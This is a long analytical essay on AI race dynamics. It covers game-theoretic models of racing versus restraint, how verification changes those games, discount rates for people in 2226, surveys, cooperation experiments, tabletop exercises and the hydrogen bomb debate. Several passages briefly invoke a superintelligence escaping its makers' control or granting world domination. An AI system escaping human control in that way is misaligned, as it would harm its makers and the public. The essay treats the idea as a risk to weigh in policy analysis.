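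In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are themselves reasons to cooperate. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people controlling it could overthrow their own government. On this basis, they give each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too.

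The argument depends mostly on the 10. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 1% could accept the military premise and still end up with a prisoner's dilemma, unless the danger of war alone is large enough to change that. Katzke and Futerman also describe how a rational state could race despite knowing the danger. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if Washington doesn't, and regards both outcomes as equally bad. Washington will then build it. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision.

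Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would gain such an advantage. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoff from racing alone until it equals the payoff from mutual restraint. But with these payoffs, a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back. They therefore also rely on the claim that one country's racing makes its rival more likely to race. In 2025 they thought no race to AGI was yet under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and anyone could download many of the leading models.

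All these tables treat the two sides as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let one state lead and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Each state is most tempted to sprint when the two are nearly level. If one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the laggard races on for a small chance to overtake. A promise from the leader then achieves nothing, because the laggard still has reason to race. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls in expecting the space for a joint pause to grow, but these reflect the fears of researchers and the public, and the model depends on the fears of governments.

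### Whether AI has a finish line

The belief in a last round rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination". In the usual scenario, one side gains this advantage through AI that improves itself, with each version building a better one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that being months behind could then mean being behind forever, and that any treaty would be unstable because each side would be too tempted to break out of it.

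Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reply that AI has no finish line and that knowledge of how to build it leaks to rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Rivals also train their systems on the outputs of better ones. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges that Chinese companies had with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the follower gets most of the benefit anyway, A − B is small, and there is less reward for haste.

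Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that the United States and its allies have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, both of which depend on factories and practical know-how. This helps the case made by Anthropic, which considers computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and urges democracies to protect their lead in it. But a lead in chips would probably survive somewhat slower model development, so it is a better argument for export controls than for developing models quickly.

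*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents advocates of racing with a dilemma. If AI is like electricity or the car, there is no race to win, since nobody "won" those technologies in a way that changed the balance of power. If AI improved itself almost overnight, its makers would have no time to correct it between versions, and safety would matter more than speed. This is a good reply to people who dismiss the danger and still insist on winning, but it is weaker against those who expect something in between, such as a two-year lead that decides a war. The atomic bomb is a mixed precedent. According to the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, coming first mattered greatly during the Second World War, but it is less clear how much it mattered in the Cold War.

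Military superiority may also achieve less than people expect. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far stronger. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not allow a safe first strike on a nuclear power, because the attacker could never test the plan and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. Yet Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects a decisive advantage will still behave as though the last round were near.

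### How verification changes the game

Verification affects the two games differently. In an assurance game it raises p, the confidence that the rival is holding back, and that can be enough to secure restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, it achieves nothing, because each side would hurry even if it were certain of the other's restraint. When the game is repeated, verification shortens the round, since a cheat collects the payoff of 5 until the other side notices and responds. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that the contest ends, and the discount rate is 2%. Restraint holds if inspectors detect cheating within a year, which makes w 0.69, but collapses if they need two years, which lowers w to 0.47.

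*Racing to Ruin* formalizes this result with a model in which two companies advance until they stop for good. The risk of a disaster that would end all profits depends on how far the more advanced company has gone. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point. If they find out slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes stable. Trust also matters, because each company may suspect that the other is a type that never stops. If that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm at first, because each company then loses little by waiting for the other to stop.

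*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low, pacing is the only one when risk is high, and both are stable at intermediate risk. Faster safety progress and a lower discount rate favour pacing. Secrecy about unreleased models makes pacing harder, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

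This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing about rivals makes everyone more reckless, but companies here can respond to what they see. When nobody can respond, a leader learns only how many precautions it can drop. A good verification scheme would therefore let each side check whether the other is keeping its word, but reveal as little as possible about how close the two are.

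That is difficult to arrange. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the computing power used in training as a stand-in for danger, since computing power is easier to check than a model's safety. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, whose options include accounting for computing power and protecting whistleblowers from their own governments. But inspections can expose military secrets. In the essay collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable.

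Katzke and Futerman accept the point for AI in general but not for superintelligence, which they expect to need huge data centres that satellites can see. Because mutual restraint is worth so much in their table, they think imperfect checks would be enough. They admit that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make a project harder to spot.

Threats can also change the game by lowering the payoff from hurrying while others hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine a proposal in which each power would be ready to sabotage or bomb any project that got too far ahead. They see some value in the extra time this could provide, but warn that a mistaken belief about what a data centre was doing could start a nuclear war.

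### From the tables to real governments

Modellers have to guess the payoffs for Beijing and Washington. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries gain and lose equally, know the same things and choose at the same time, and they list each assumption as a limitation. Within one country, a president facing an election, a chip exporter and a general may also rank the four outcomes differently.

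Governments also have moves that the tables leave out. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which former officials and researchers played the great powers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely.

People also choose less calmly than the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and brought a larger immediate reward, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Unsafe choices came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not just from appetite for risk. However, participants bore only their own risk, whereas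 an AI catastrophe would also harm people who had no part in the race.

People in 2226 are not players in any of these games, so an outcome that suits both sides can still be terrible for them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies lose only their profits in a disaster. Suppose that joint progress at full speed raises each company's profits by 10% a year and that safety knowledge advances half as fast as AI can. Two companies that start at the safety threshold then prefer pacing to racing only if racing carries the equivalent of a constant risk of at least 5% a year. At 4% a year, both would rather race even if they trusted each other completely, although the chance of disaster within a decade would be about one in three.

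## Surveys and market prices: the weight people give to the far future

Researchers can measure how much weight living people give to those who will be alive in 2226 by asking experts for a discount rate or by looking at what buyers pay for assets that last for centuries. The results don't settle how much weight people in 2226 deserve, because those people can't take part in today's surveys or markets, and majorities have often been wrong about the interests of people who had no vote.

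### Asking economists, then philosophers

Weitzman's argument for a falling discount rate needed a measure of how much experts disagreed, so Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, asked 2,160 economists which real interest rate they would use for projects against climate change. Their answers ran from −3% to 27%, with an average of about 4% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Weitzman fitted a smooth curve to these answers and averaged the present values they implied. By this method, a $1 trillion loss in 200 years counts for about $48 billion today, compared with $392 million at the average rate.

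This treats each economist's opinion as a rate that might be the true one. If the economists were instead all estimating the same future interest rate with independent errors, the average of 2,160 estimates would be accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point, and the effective rate would hardly fall. We can't tell from the survey which interpretation is right, because Weitzman didn't ask the economists for their reasons.

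Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, identified 627 researchers who had published on social discounting in 103 leading economics journals since 2000, and received usable survey answers from 197 of them in 2014. The respondents imagined advising an international organisation on public projects with effects on later generations. For a period of more than 100 years, they gave a recommended discount rate, the range they would be comfortable with, and a separate value for each part of the Ramsey rule.

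The median recommended discount rate was 2%. More than three-quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. That range still allows large disagreement, because over 200 years a loss counts for 50 times as much at 1% as at 3%.

Most of the experts also departed from the Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's numbers into the rule, the average result was 3.5%, but the experts recommended 2.3% on average. Experts who commented on uncertainty or on the growing scarcity of natural goods recommended lower rates than the others. The choice between ethics and markets made a bigger difference. Someone who relied only on ethical considerations would recommend a rate about two percentage points lower than someone who relied only on market returns.

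Critics could say that economists have no special training in ethics. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, therefore put the same questions to philosophers who had written about discounting:

| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Took part | 197 of 627 | 29 of 46 |
| Gave any numbers | 185 | 15 |
| Recommended discount rate, median | 2.0% | 2.4% |
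| Recommended discount rate, average | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| Pure time preference (δ), median | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| How fast extra income loses value (η), median | 1 | 1.25 |
| Weight on ethics rather than market returns, median | 70% | 80% |

The two groups reach similar discount rates because their differences cancel out. Philosophers are less willing to discount later lives merely for being later, but they care more about inequality, so they give more weight to today's generation, which will be poorer than later ones if growth continues. At growth of 1.6% a year, the economists' median forecast, both sets of values give a rate of 2.1%. If growth stopped, the philosophers' rate would be 0.075% and the economists' 0.5%, and the philosophers would count a loss in 2226 more than twice as heavily as the economists would. If AI raised growth to 10%, the philosophers' rate would be 12.6% and the economists'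 10.5%. The two groups therefore agree only if growth stays close to its current rate. None of the economists forecast long-run growth above 5%.

Only 11 of the philosophers recommended a discount rate, and nearly half of those who took part gave no numbers. Several doubted that a single rate could express what is fair between generations. One wanted to drop the wealth effect for wrongful harm to later people. On that view, a company that endangers people in 2226 couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that they will probably be rich.

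### What house buyers pay for distant rents

Some British homes come with contracts that last for centuries, whereas inflation-proof British government bonds run for decades. A freehold gives its buyer a property permanently, while a leasehold gives it for a fixed period, often 99, 125 or 999 years, after which it returns to the freeholder. In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014) used this difference to find out what buyers pay for benefits more than a century away.

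Suppose that a flat costs £500,000 as a freehold and £425,000 with 100 years left on the lease. Both buyers can live there or collect rent for the next 100 years, so the extra £75,000 is the price today of all the rent after that. Let D be the yearly rent, g its growth rate, r the discount rate and T the number of years left on the lease. The value of all future rent, and so of the freehold, is:

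D / (r − g)

Rent from year T onwards starts from a higher level because of growth, but buyers discount it for T years. Its share of the freehold's value is the gap between the two prices:

gap = e^(−(r − g)T)

Solving for the discount rate gives:

r = g − ln(gap) / T

In the example, the gap is 15%, and −ln(0.15) / 100 is 1.9%. Giglio and colleagues estimate that rents grow 0.7% a year after inflation, so the discount rate is 1.9% + 0.7% = 2.6%. With a gap of 10%, it would be 3.0%.

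They estimated the real gaps from almost 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales between 2004 and 2013, comparing flats of similar size, age and condition in the same small area. The last column below applies the formula to the middle of each range:

| Years left on the lease | Price below a similar freehold | Implied discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80–99 | 16% | 2.7% |
| 100–124 | 10% | 2.8% |
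| 125–149 | 8% | 2.5% |
| 150–300 | 3% | 2.3% |
| 700 or more | None | – |

In Singapore, where they had data on about 380,000 sales, leases with 96 to 100 years left sold for 11.8% less than freeholds. The discount rates these prices imply are far below the return on housing as a whole, which Giglio and colleagues conservatively put at 6.5%. At that rate, the £75,000 in the example would shrink to about £1,500. Buyers therefore seem to use a much lower rate for distant rents than for near ones. Since rents are risky, the rate for a safe payment should be lower still.

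Giglio and colleagues checked whether London flats on short leases are worse than those on long ones. Asking rents for about 29,000 flats showed no systematic difference by lease length, which suggests that tenants, at least, did not think so. Buyers also paid as much for leases of 700 years or more as for freeholds, so a general dislike of leases is unlikely to explain the lower prices of short leases.

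But the result has become less secure. Silva and Szumilo (2026), in *Rates of discount past*, repeated the British study with public records. They found the same basic link between shorter leases and lower prices, but it disappeared when they compared flats within the same building or allowed for the original length of the lease. In the 2014 study, allowing for the original length had made little difference. The link may have disappeared because buildings with short leases differ in ways that tenants don't pay for. It could also be that too little variation remained to measure the link, because flats that started with the same lease usually have similar time left.

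*The Time Value of Housing* (2017) studied London leases sold between 1987 and 1992, before most owners had a right to extend them. Excluding rent growth, it found a rate of about 3% at 100 years, compared with about 2% in the 2014 study. *Dynamics of the long-term housing yield*, by Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian, used thousands of lease extensions, which lengthen a lease while the flat stays the same. It found that the long-run yield, which corresponds to r − g, stayed at around 5% until the 2008 financial crisis and had fallen to 2.7% by 2024. At 5%, rents after year 100 make up 0.7% of a home's value, and at 2.7% they make up 6.7%. The duty to people in the 22nd century can hardly have grown tenfold in 16 years, so market prices are a poor measure of it.

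A buyer also doesn't need to care about anyone in the 22nd century to pay for rent that far ahead. She only needs to expect the next buyer to pay for it, and that buyer can reason the same way. The prices are therefore evidence that ordinary people don't treat distant money as worthless, which is useful against anyone who claims that markets require 7%. They don't show whether people would give up anything for strangers.

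### Interest rates and expectations of AI

Some economists use market prices to find out what investors expect from AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, consider a future in which AI raises world economic growth above 30% a year and one in which it causes human extinction. Investors would save less now if they expected to become rich or to die, so either expectation should push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation.

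When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in an online post, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. To support the link between real rates and growth, they showed that higher real rates on inflation-proof bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia had tended to precede faster growth. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only two or three decades and the forecasts overlap.

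Rates have since risen, and in July 2026 the 30-year American real yield reached 3.05%, its highest since 2010, according to the investment firm Real Investment Advice (2026). Under the Ramsey rule, with δ at 0.5% and η at 1, that yield fits steady growth of about 2.5% a year, far below explosive growth. It also fits growth of 2% with a 0.55% yearly risk of extinction, or about 15% over 30 years. We can't tell which is right from the yield alone, and it could have risen for reasons unrelated to AI.

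Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tested whether AI explains the rise in the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. By their estimate, this rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Over the three-day periods around major AI releases, it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

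Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that yields moved in the same direction over longer periods. Around the dates of 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025, some long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell most when forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI closer. In the simplest model, this means that good news about AI made investors expect slower consumption growth or a smaller chance of extinction, which is hard to believe.

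One possible explanation is that the gains go to people who own shares, so those who hold safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more. In a model along these lines by Caleb Maresca of New York University, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The pattern may also depend on which releases researchers include. Yields rose by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical release of a model that anyone can download, and including these releases makes the overall effect hard to distinguish from zero (*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025)).

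If investors did come to fear extinction, Chow and colleagues' reasoning implies that market interest rates would rise, by about one percentage point for a yearly extinction risk of 1%. Officials who take their discount rate from the market would then spend less on preventing extinction because investors thought it more likely.

### Asking about speed, extinction and China

When surveys ask AI researchers directly about the risk of extinction, the answers depend on the wording. In a 2022 survey with 738 respondents, which Chow and colleagues cite, the median respondent saw a 10% chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. When the question asked about the same outcome from AI by any route, the median was 5%. These answers are inconsistent, because the broader event includes the narrower one. Mentioning loss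 of control probably made the danger easier to imagine. Katja Grace and colleagues found the same two medians when they surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Those researchers also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

The public leans more clearly towards caution. In spring 2025 Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of its rivals in technology. 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for a pause in 2023, polled 2,000 American adults about AI that surpasses humans. It reported that 64% thought nobody should build such AI until it was proven safe and controllable,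 or should ever build it. The shared result is more credible because the sponsors lean in opposite directions. Both polls came before the 2026 dispute over pacing.

Gallup's question about rules did not mention a rival. In the same survey, nearly four in five Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. More than half must therefore have wanted both the rules and the lead. People who accept the necessity claim would say Americans can't have both, but respondents did not have to choose in either question.

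A poll question that asked people to weigh competition against the risks of AI would have to say what China does. Someone can consistently support slowing down if China does too and oppose slowing down alone. Hassabis and Amodei have said much the same about their competitors. But a pollster who asks whether America should slow down "even if China doesn't" assumes that China will build the technology anyway. A fall in support would show how people respond to that assumption, not that the assumption is true or that they care less about safety.

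## Experiments: getting groups to leave enough for the next generation

Poll respondents can support caution without giving anything up. In an experiment, researchers can make caution cost players money, change one rule at a time and see who still chooses it. Several teams have done this with games in which each group of players decides how much to leave for the next group.

### Five players and a pool

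Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, designed the intergenerational goods game:

1. Five players, who make up one generation, receive a pool of 100 units.
2. Each player takes between 0 and 20 units, which are worth money.
3. If the five take 50 units or fewer between them, the pool refills to 100 for the next generation. If they take more, it stays empty and all later players get nothing.
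4. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another follows, so a game lasts five generations on average.

A fair share is ten units. Anyone who takes only that much does so at her own expense, because later players can't repay her.

When players chose freely, 68% took ten units or fewer, but one greedy player was often enough to empty the pool. Of the 18 games that reached a second generation, only four still had a full pool by then, and none had one by the fourth. In another version, the five players voted by each proposing an amount, and everyone received the median. All 20 pools survived to the end of their games. Hauser and colleagues also tried voting under harder conditions, with a limit of 40 or 30 units or a smaller chance of another generation. The pools still survived 71% to 94% of the time.

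The vote let a majority restrain a greedy minority. If 68% of people are willing to take only ten units, a random group of five has about a 15% chance of consisting entirely of such people, but an 81% chance of including at least three. The vote also reassured people who would hold back only if others did, and the share who proposed ten units or fewer rose to 88%, which gives a group a 98.6% chance of having a cooperative majority. A pool with an 81% chance of surviving each generation has a 23% chance of lasting seven generations, while one with a 98.6% chance of surviving each generation has a 90% chance.

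### When the vote binds only some players

Hauser and colleagues also ran a version in which the vote bound only three of the five players in each generation. The other two took what they liked and did not learn the result of the vote. In this version, 70% of the first generations left a full pool, but only 32% of all generations did. In simulations based on the players' choices, 1.5% of pools were still full after 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone.

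An AI agreement that some developers sign and others ignore has the same weakness. However, the players outside the vote could always ruin the pool, whereas developers far behind the leaders might not be able to do much damage for some years. In the pool game, what a player earns doesn't depend on how much others in her generation take, so a selfish player has no reason to want a binding rule. But in a race that is a prisoner's dilemma, even selfish rivals would prefer a rule that holds them all back. That should make an agreement easier to reach, but nothing could enforce it between Washington and Beijing the way the experimenters' software automatically enforced the vote.

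Players may be able to do some of the enforcing themselves. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, asked groups to pay for something that only later groups would enjoy. Groups seldom raised enough when contributions were voluntary. Letting players punish others in their own generation helped, but only partly.

### One person who speaks for later groups

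Voting works only if a majority already cares about the next generation. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tried to change what group members cared about as they discussed their choice. Groups of three Japanese students had ten minutes to choose between 3,600 yen (option A) and 2,700 yen (option B), and to agree on how to share the money. Each choice of A cut both amounts by 900 yen for every later group in the chain. In one chain, all five groups chose A, and the last group got nothing.

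In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow. Kamijo and colleagues call this person an imaginary future generation. The representative's payment still depended on the group's choice, so the representative had no financial reason to argue for B.

| | No representative | One representative |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose the sustainable option | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
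| Ordinary members who ended up favouring it | 28% | 54% |
| Average length of discussion | 3.5 minutes | 5.9 minutes |

The second row is the most informative because it excludes the representatives, and it shows that they changed other people's minds as well as adding their own voice. Representatives also made the most difference in groups with at least one member whom a questionnaire had classed as not especially generous. None of the nine such groups without a representative chose B, but 13 of the 21 with one did.

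The evidence is weaker than the number of groups, 60, suggests, because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so their decisions were not independent. There were only 12 chains, which averaged 1.4 sustainable choices out of five without a representative and three out of five with one. Kamijo and colleagues add that students may have wanted to please the professors who ran the experiment, and that participants could see the next players sitting in the waiting room. Each group also had only three members, so one representative held a third of the votes.

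### Future Design in towns and abroad

Tatsuyoshi Saijo, one of the economists behind the experiment, has built a wider programme on the idea. In *Future Design for Sustainable Nature and Societies*, Saijo (2022) argues for changing how societies make decisions so that those decisions serve later generations. He thinks people can become happier by giving up a gain for those who come later, and that suitable institutions can bring out this capacity.

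The best-known trial took place in Yahaba, a town in northern Japan. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) describes how some residents discussed the town's future as themselves while others took the part of people living there in 2060. The two sides then negotiated a common list of policies, and more than half of the agreed measures came from those speaking for 2060. This is encouraging, but the residents were choosing priorities for a plan and did not have to pay for them immediately. *Designing research strategy and technology innovation for sustainability* (Hara, Miura and colleagues, 2023) later applied the method to research planning, using metallurgy as a case. That is closer to the choices AI developers face, although metallurgists who choose a slower line of research are not usually racing a foreign power.

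When economists from the same Japanese university tried the method in Bangladesh, representatives did little to change the choices of city dwellers, so the economists developed an alternative. A player first imagines being in the next generation and says what she would want the present one to do, then makes her own choice. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, tested this on individuals in 36 different situations. People tended to choose selfishly if earlier players had done so or if little was left to protect, and the exercise countered that tendency.

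*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* describes a far larger experiment, with about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Some of them wrote a letter to a child who would read it as an adult in about 2055, describing what they had done to keep the planet habitable. Writing the letter raised support for climate policy by 2.6%, more than any of the ten other techniques tested. None of the 11 techniques made people work harder on a tedious task that paid for planting trees. Stating support for a policy is easier than making an effort, and slowing down AI would require a real sacrifice.

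### Not knowing where the danger starts

Players in the pool game knew exactly how much they could safely take. Nobody knows at what level of capability AI would become uncontrollable, or whether there is a single such level. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation. Players in groups of ten contributed tokens to avert a disaster that would cost every member money if the total fell short of a threshold.

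Suppose, with amounts close to theirs, that the group needs 150 tokens, a token costs its giver €1, and the disaster would cost each member €15. If the group has 149 tokens, a member who adds the last one pays €1 and saves herself €15. The threshold makes it in her interest to give, so this is an assurance game.

If the threshold could instead be anywhere between 100 and 200 tokens, with every value equally likely, each additional token in that range lowers the probability of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €1.50 to the ten members together, but only 15 cents to the member who pays €1 for it. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, although the disaster is just as bad as before.

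The players behaved much as this reasoning predicts. When they knew the threshold, groups almost always avoided the disaster, even if they were unsure how much it would cost them. When they did not know the threshold, cooperation collapsed. Players then pledged less than they had proposed, and contributed less than they had pledged.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would collapse abruptly once uncertainty about the threshold passed a certain level, and their laboratory results strongly supported the prediction. In the example, if the threshold lies within a range of W tokens, contributing one token lowers the risk by 1/W. That reduction is worth €15/W to the giver, so she gains by contributing only if W is below 15.

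In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when players knew the threshold, and groups did worst when players knew neither the threshold nor how likely each possible value was. Frontier AI resembles the case where groups did worst, since experts disagree about the odds. Groups also did better when members showed from the start that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly. These results suggest that research locating the point at which AI becomes dangerous would help cooperation more than further proof of how bad a disaster could be.

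### How much an hour in a laboratory can tell us

The stakes in these games were tiny. Leaving a fair share in the pool cost a player at most 50 cents, and choosing the sustainable option in the Japanese game cost each student about 300 yen. Hauser and colleagues note that people in other games are about as generous online as in laboratories where the sums are ten times larger. Even so, the players' situation was very different from that of a company that would lose billions of dollars and whose managers answer to shareholders.

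The time scale is even less realistic. The Japanese groups followed each other within 90 minutes. In *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, the next generation was four people who came about a week later. Such games reproduce the feature that Gardiner stressed, that later players can neither reward nor punish earlier ones, but not the distance between generations. Players know that the next group will be people much like themselves. They can also be certain that restraint helps that group, whereas advocates of racing dispute that restraint on AI would help later generations.

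People are probably less generous to generations further in the future. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), some players had a 50% chance of inheriting the pool themselves. Those players left more, unless the experimenters also played recordings of people chatting, which may have made the group seem larger. Nobody alive today has such a stake in 2226. A survey experiment, *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, came closer to a two-century horizon by telling participants how many descendants they were likely to have over the next 250 years. Participants gave less weight to more distant generations when dividing resources.

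The laboratory percentages are therefore poor forecasts of how a government would treat people in 2226. The comparisons between rules are more useful, because players faced the same small stakes and short delays whether they chose freely or were bound by a vote. Hauser and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory and found that, among 128 countries, the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies. The link held after they controlled for income, corruption and several other factors. They call it preliminary because it doesn't show that democracy caused the more sustainable policies.

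### Tabletop exercises on AI races

In a tabletop exercise, participants play governments or companies in an invented crisis. The setting is far more detailed than a pool of 100 units, but organisers usually change too many things at once to identify what caused an outcome.

The longest-running exercise of this kind on AI is *Intelligence Rising*, in which players represent the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. These facilitators observed that races made the simulated world less stable and that players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. They also found that cybersecurity mattered a great deal and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game.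 The findings rest on the facilitators' recollections, and some of them helped to create the game. It is also hard to tell how much of what they saw came from the players and how much from the rules.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a narrower RAND exercise in which participants advised the American president. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, even if it required bypassing usual government procedures. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Everyone had received the same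 reports, so the disagreement came from their beliefs about AGI.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that international negotiations moved too slowly to help once a crisis had begun, and that governments had to rely on whatever information the developer chose to share. Both findings are reasons to make agreements and secure access to information before a crisis, although the speed of the negotiations depended partly on how much time the organisers allowed.

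Girven describes RAND's series of sessions as a "growing empirical base for understanding the human side of AGI policy". The sessions record how informed people argue under pressure, but they can't show how much the news from China changed the advice, because all six runs used the same scenario and none had China holding back. Organisers also decide the consequences, as the moderator did in the simulation TIME described. RAND's participants had to judge whether the Chinese timetable was believable, and there was no real Chinese programme to check their answer against.

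## The historical record: four technologies decided under pressure

Unlike the players in an exercise, historians can often find out whether a feared rival was building the technology, and doctors can measure the harm after some decades. Four cases allow this kind of check: the hydrogen bomb, leaded petrol, the American renunciation of biological weapons, and the burial of nuclear waste. For each, this section asks what people claimed was necessary, who argued for long-term interests, what governments decided and what happened next. The answers test the three premises of the necessity claim: that the rival would go ahead anyway, that coming second would be much worse, and that delay would not lower the risk.

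### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, ending the American monopoly. The physicist Edward Teller and his allies in Congress wanted to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to start fusion, the joining of light atoms, and its designers can make it as powerful as they like by adding cheap fuel. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York (1975) explains why Teller's side considered the bomb necessary. They thought the Soviets were bound to succeed eventually, so holding back would make the United States a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst. York was a physicist and the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government set up to work on hydrogen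 bombs.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, consulted its General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee met for two days in October, and all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the Super. They still supported other work on nuclear weapons, asking for more uranium and plutonium, atomic bombs suited to the battlefield, and continued experiments in which a little fusion strengthens a fission explosion. They also thought the Super could probably be built, putting the chance of a working one within five years at better than even.

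Six of the eight wrote that nobody should ever produce the Super, because it "might become a weapon of genocide" and its dangers to mankind far outweighed any military advantage. They argued that American work would not deter the Soviets from building the bomb, and that if the Soviets ever used one, the existing stock of atomic bombs would allow a comparable reprisal. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, in a separate opinion, called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that Washington invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that even without inspectors, instruments would probably detect another country's test, and that nobody could develop the bomb without testing it.

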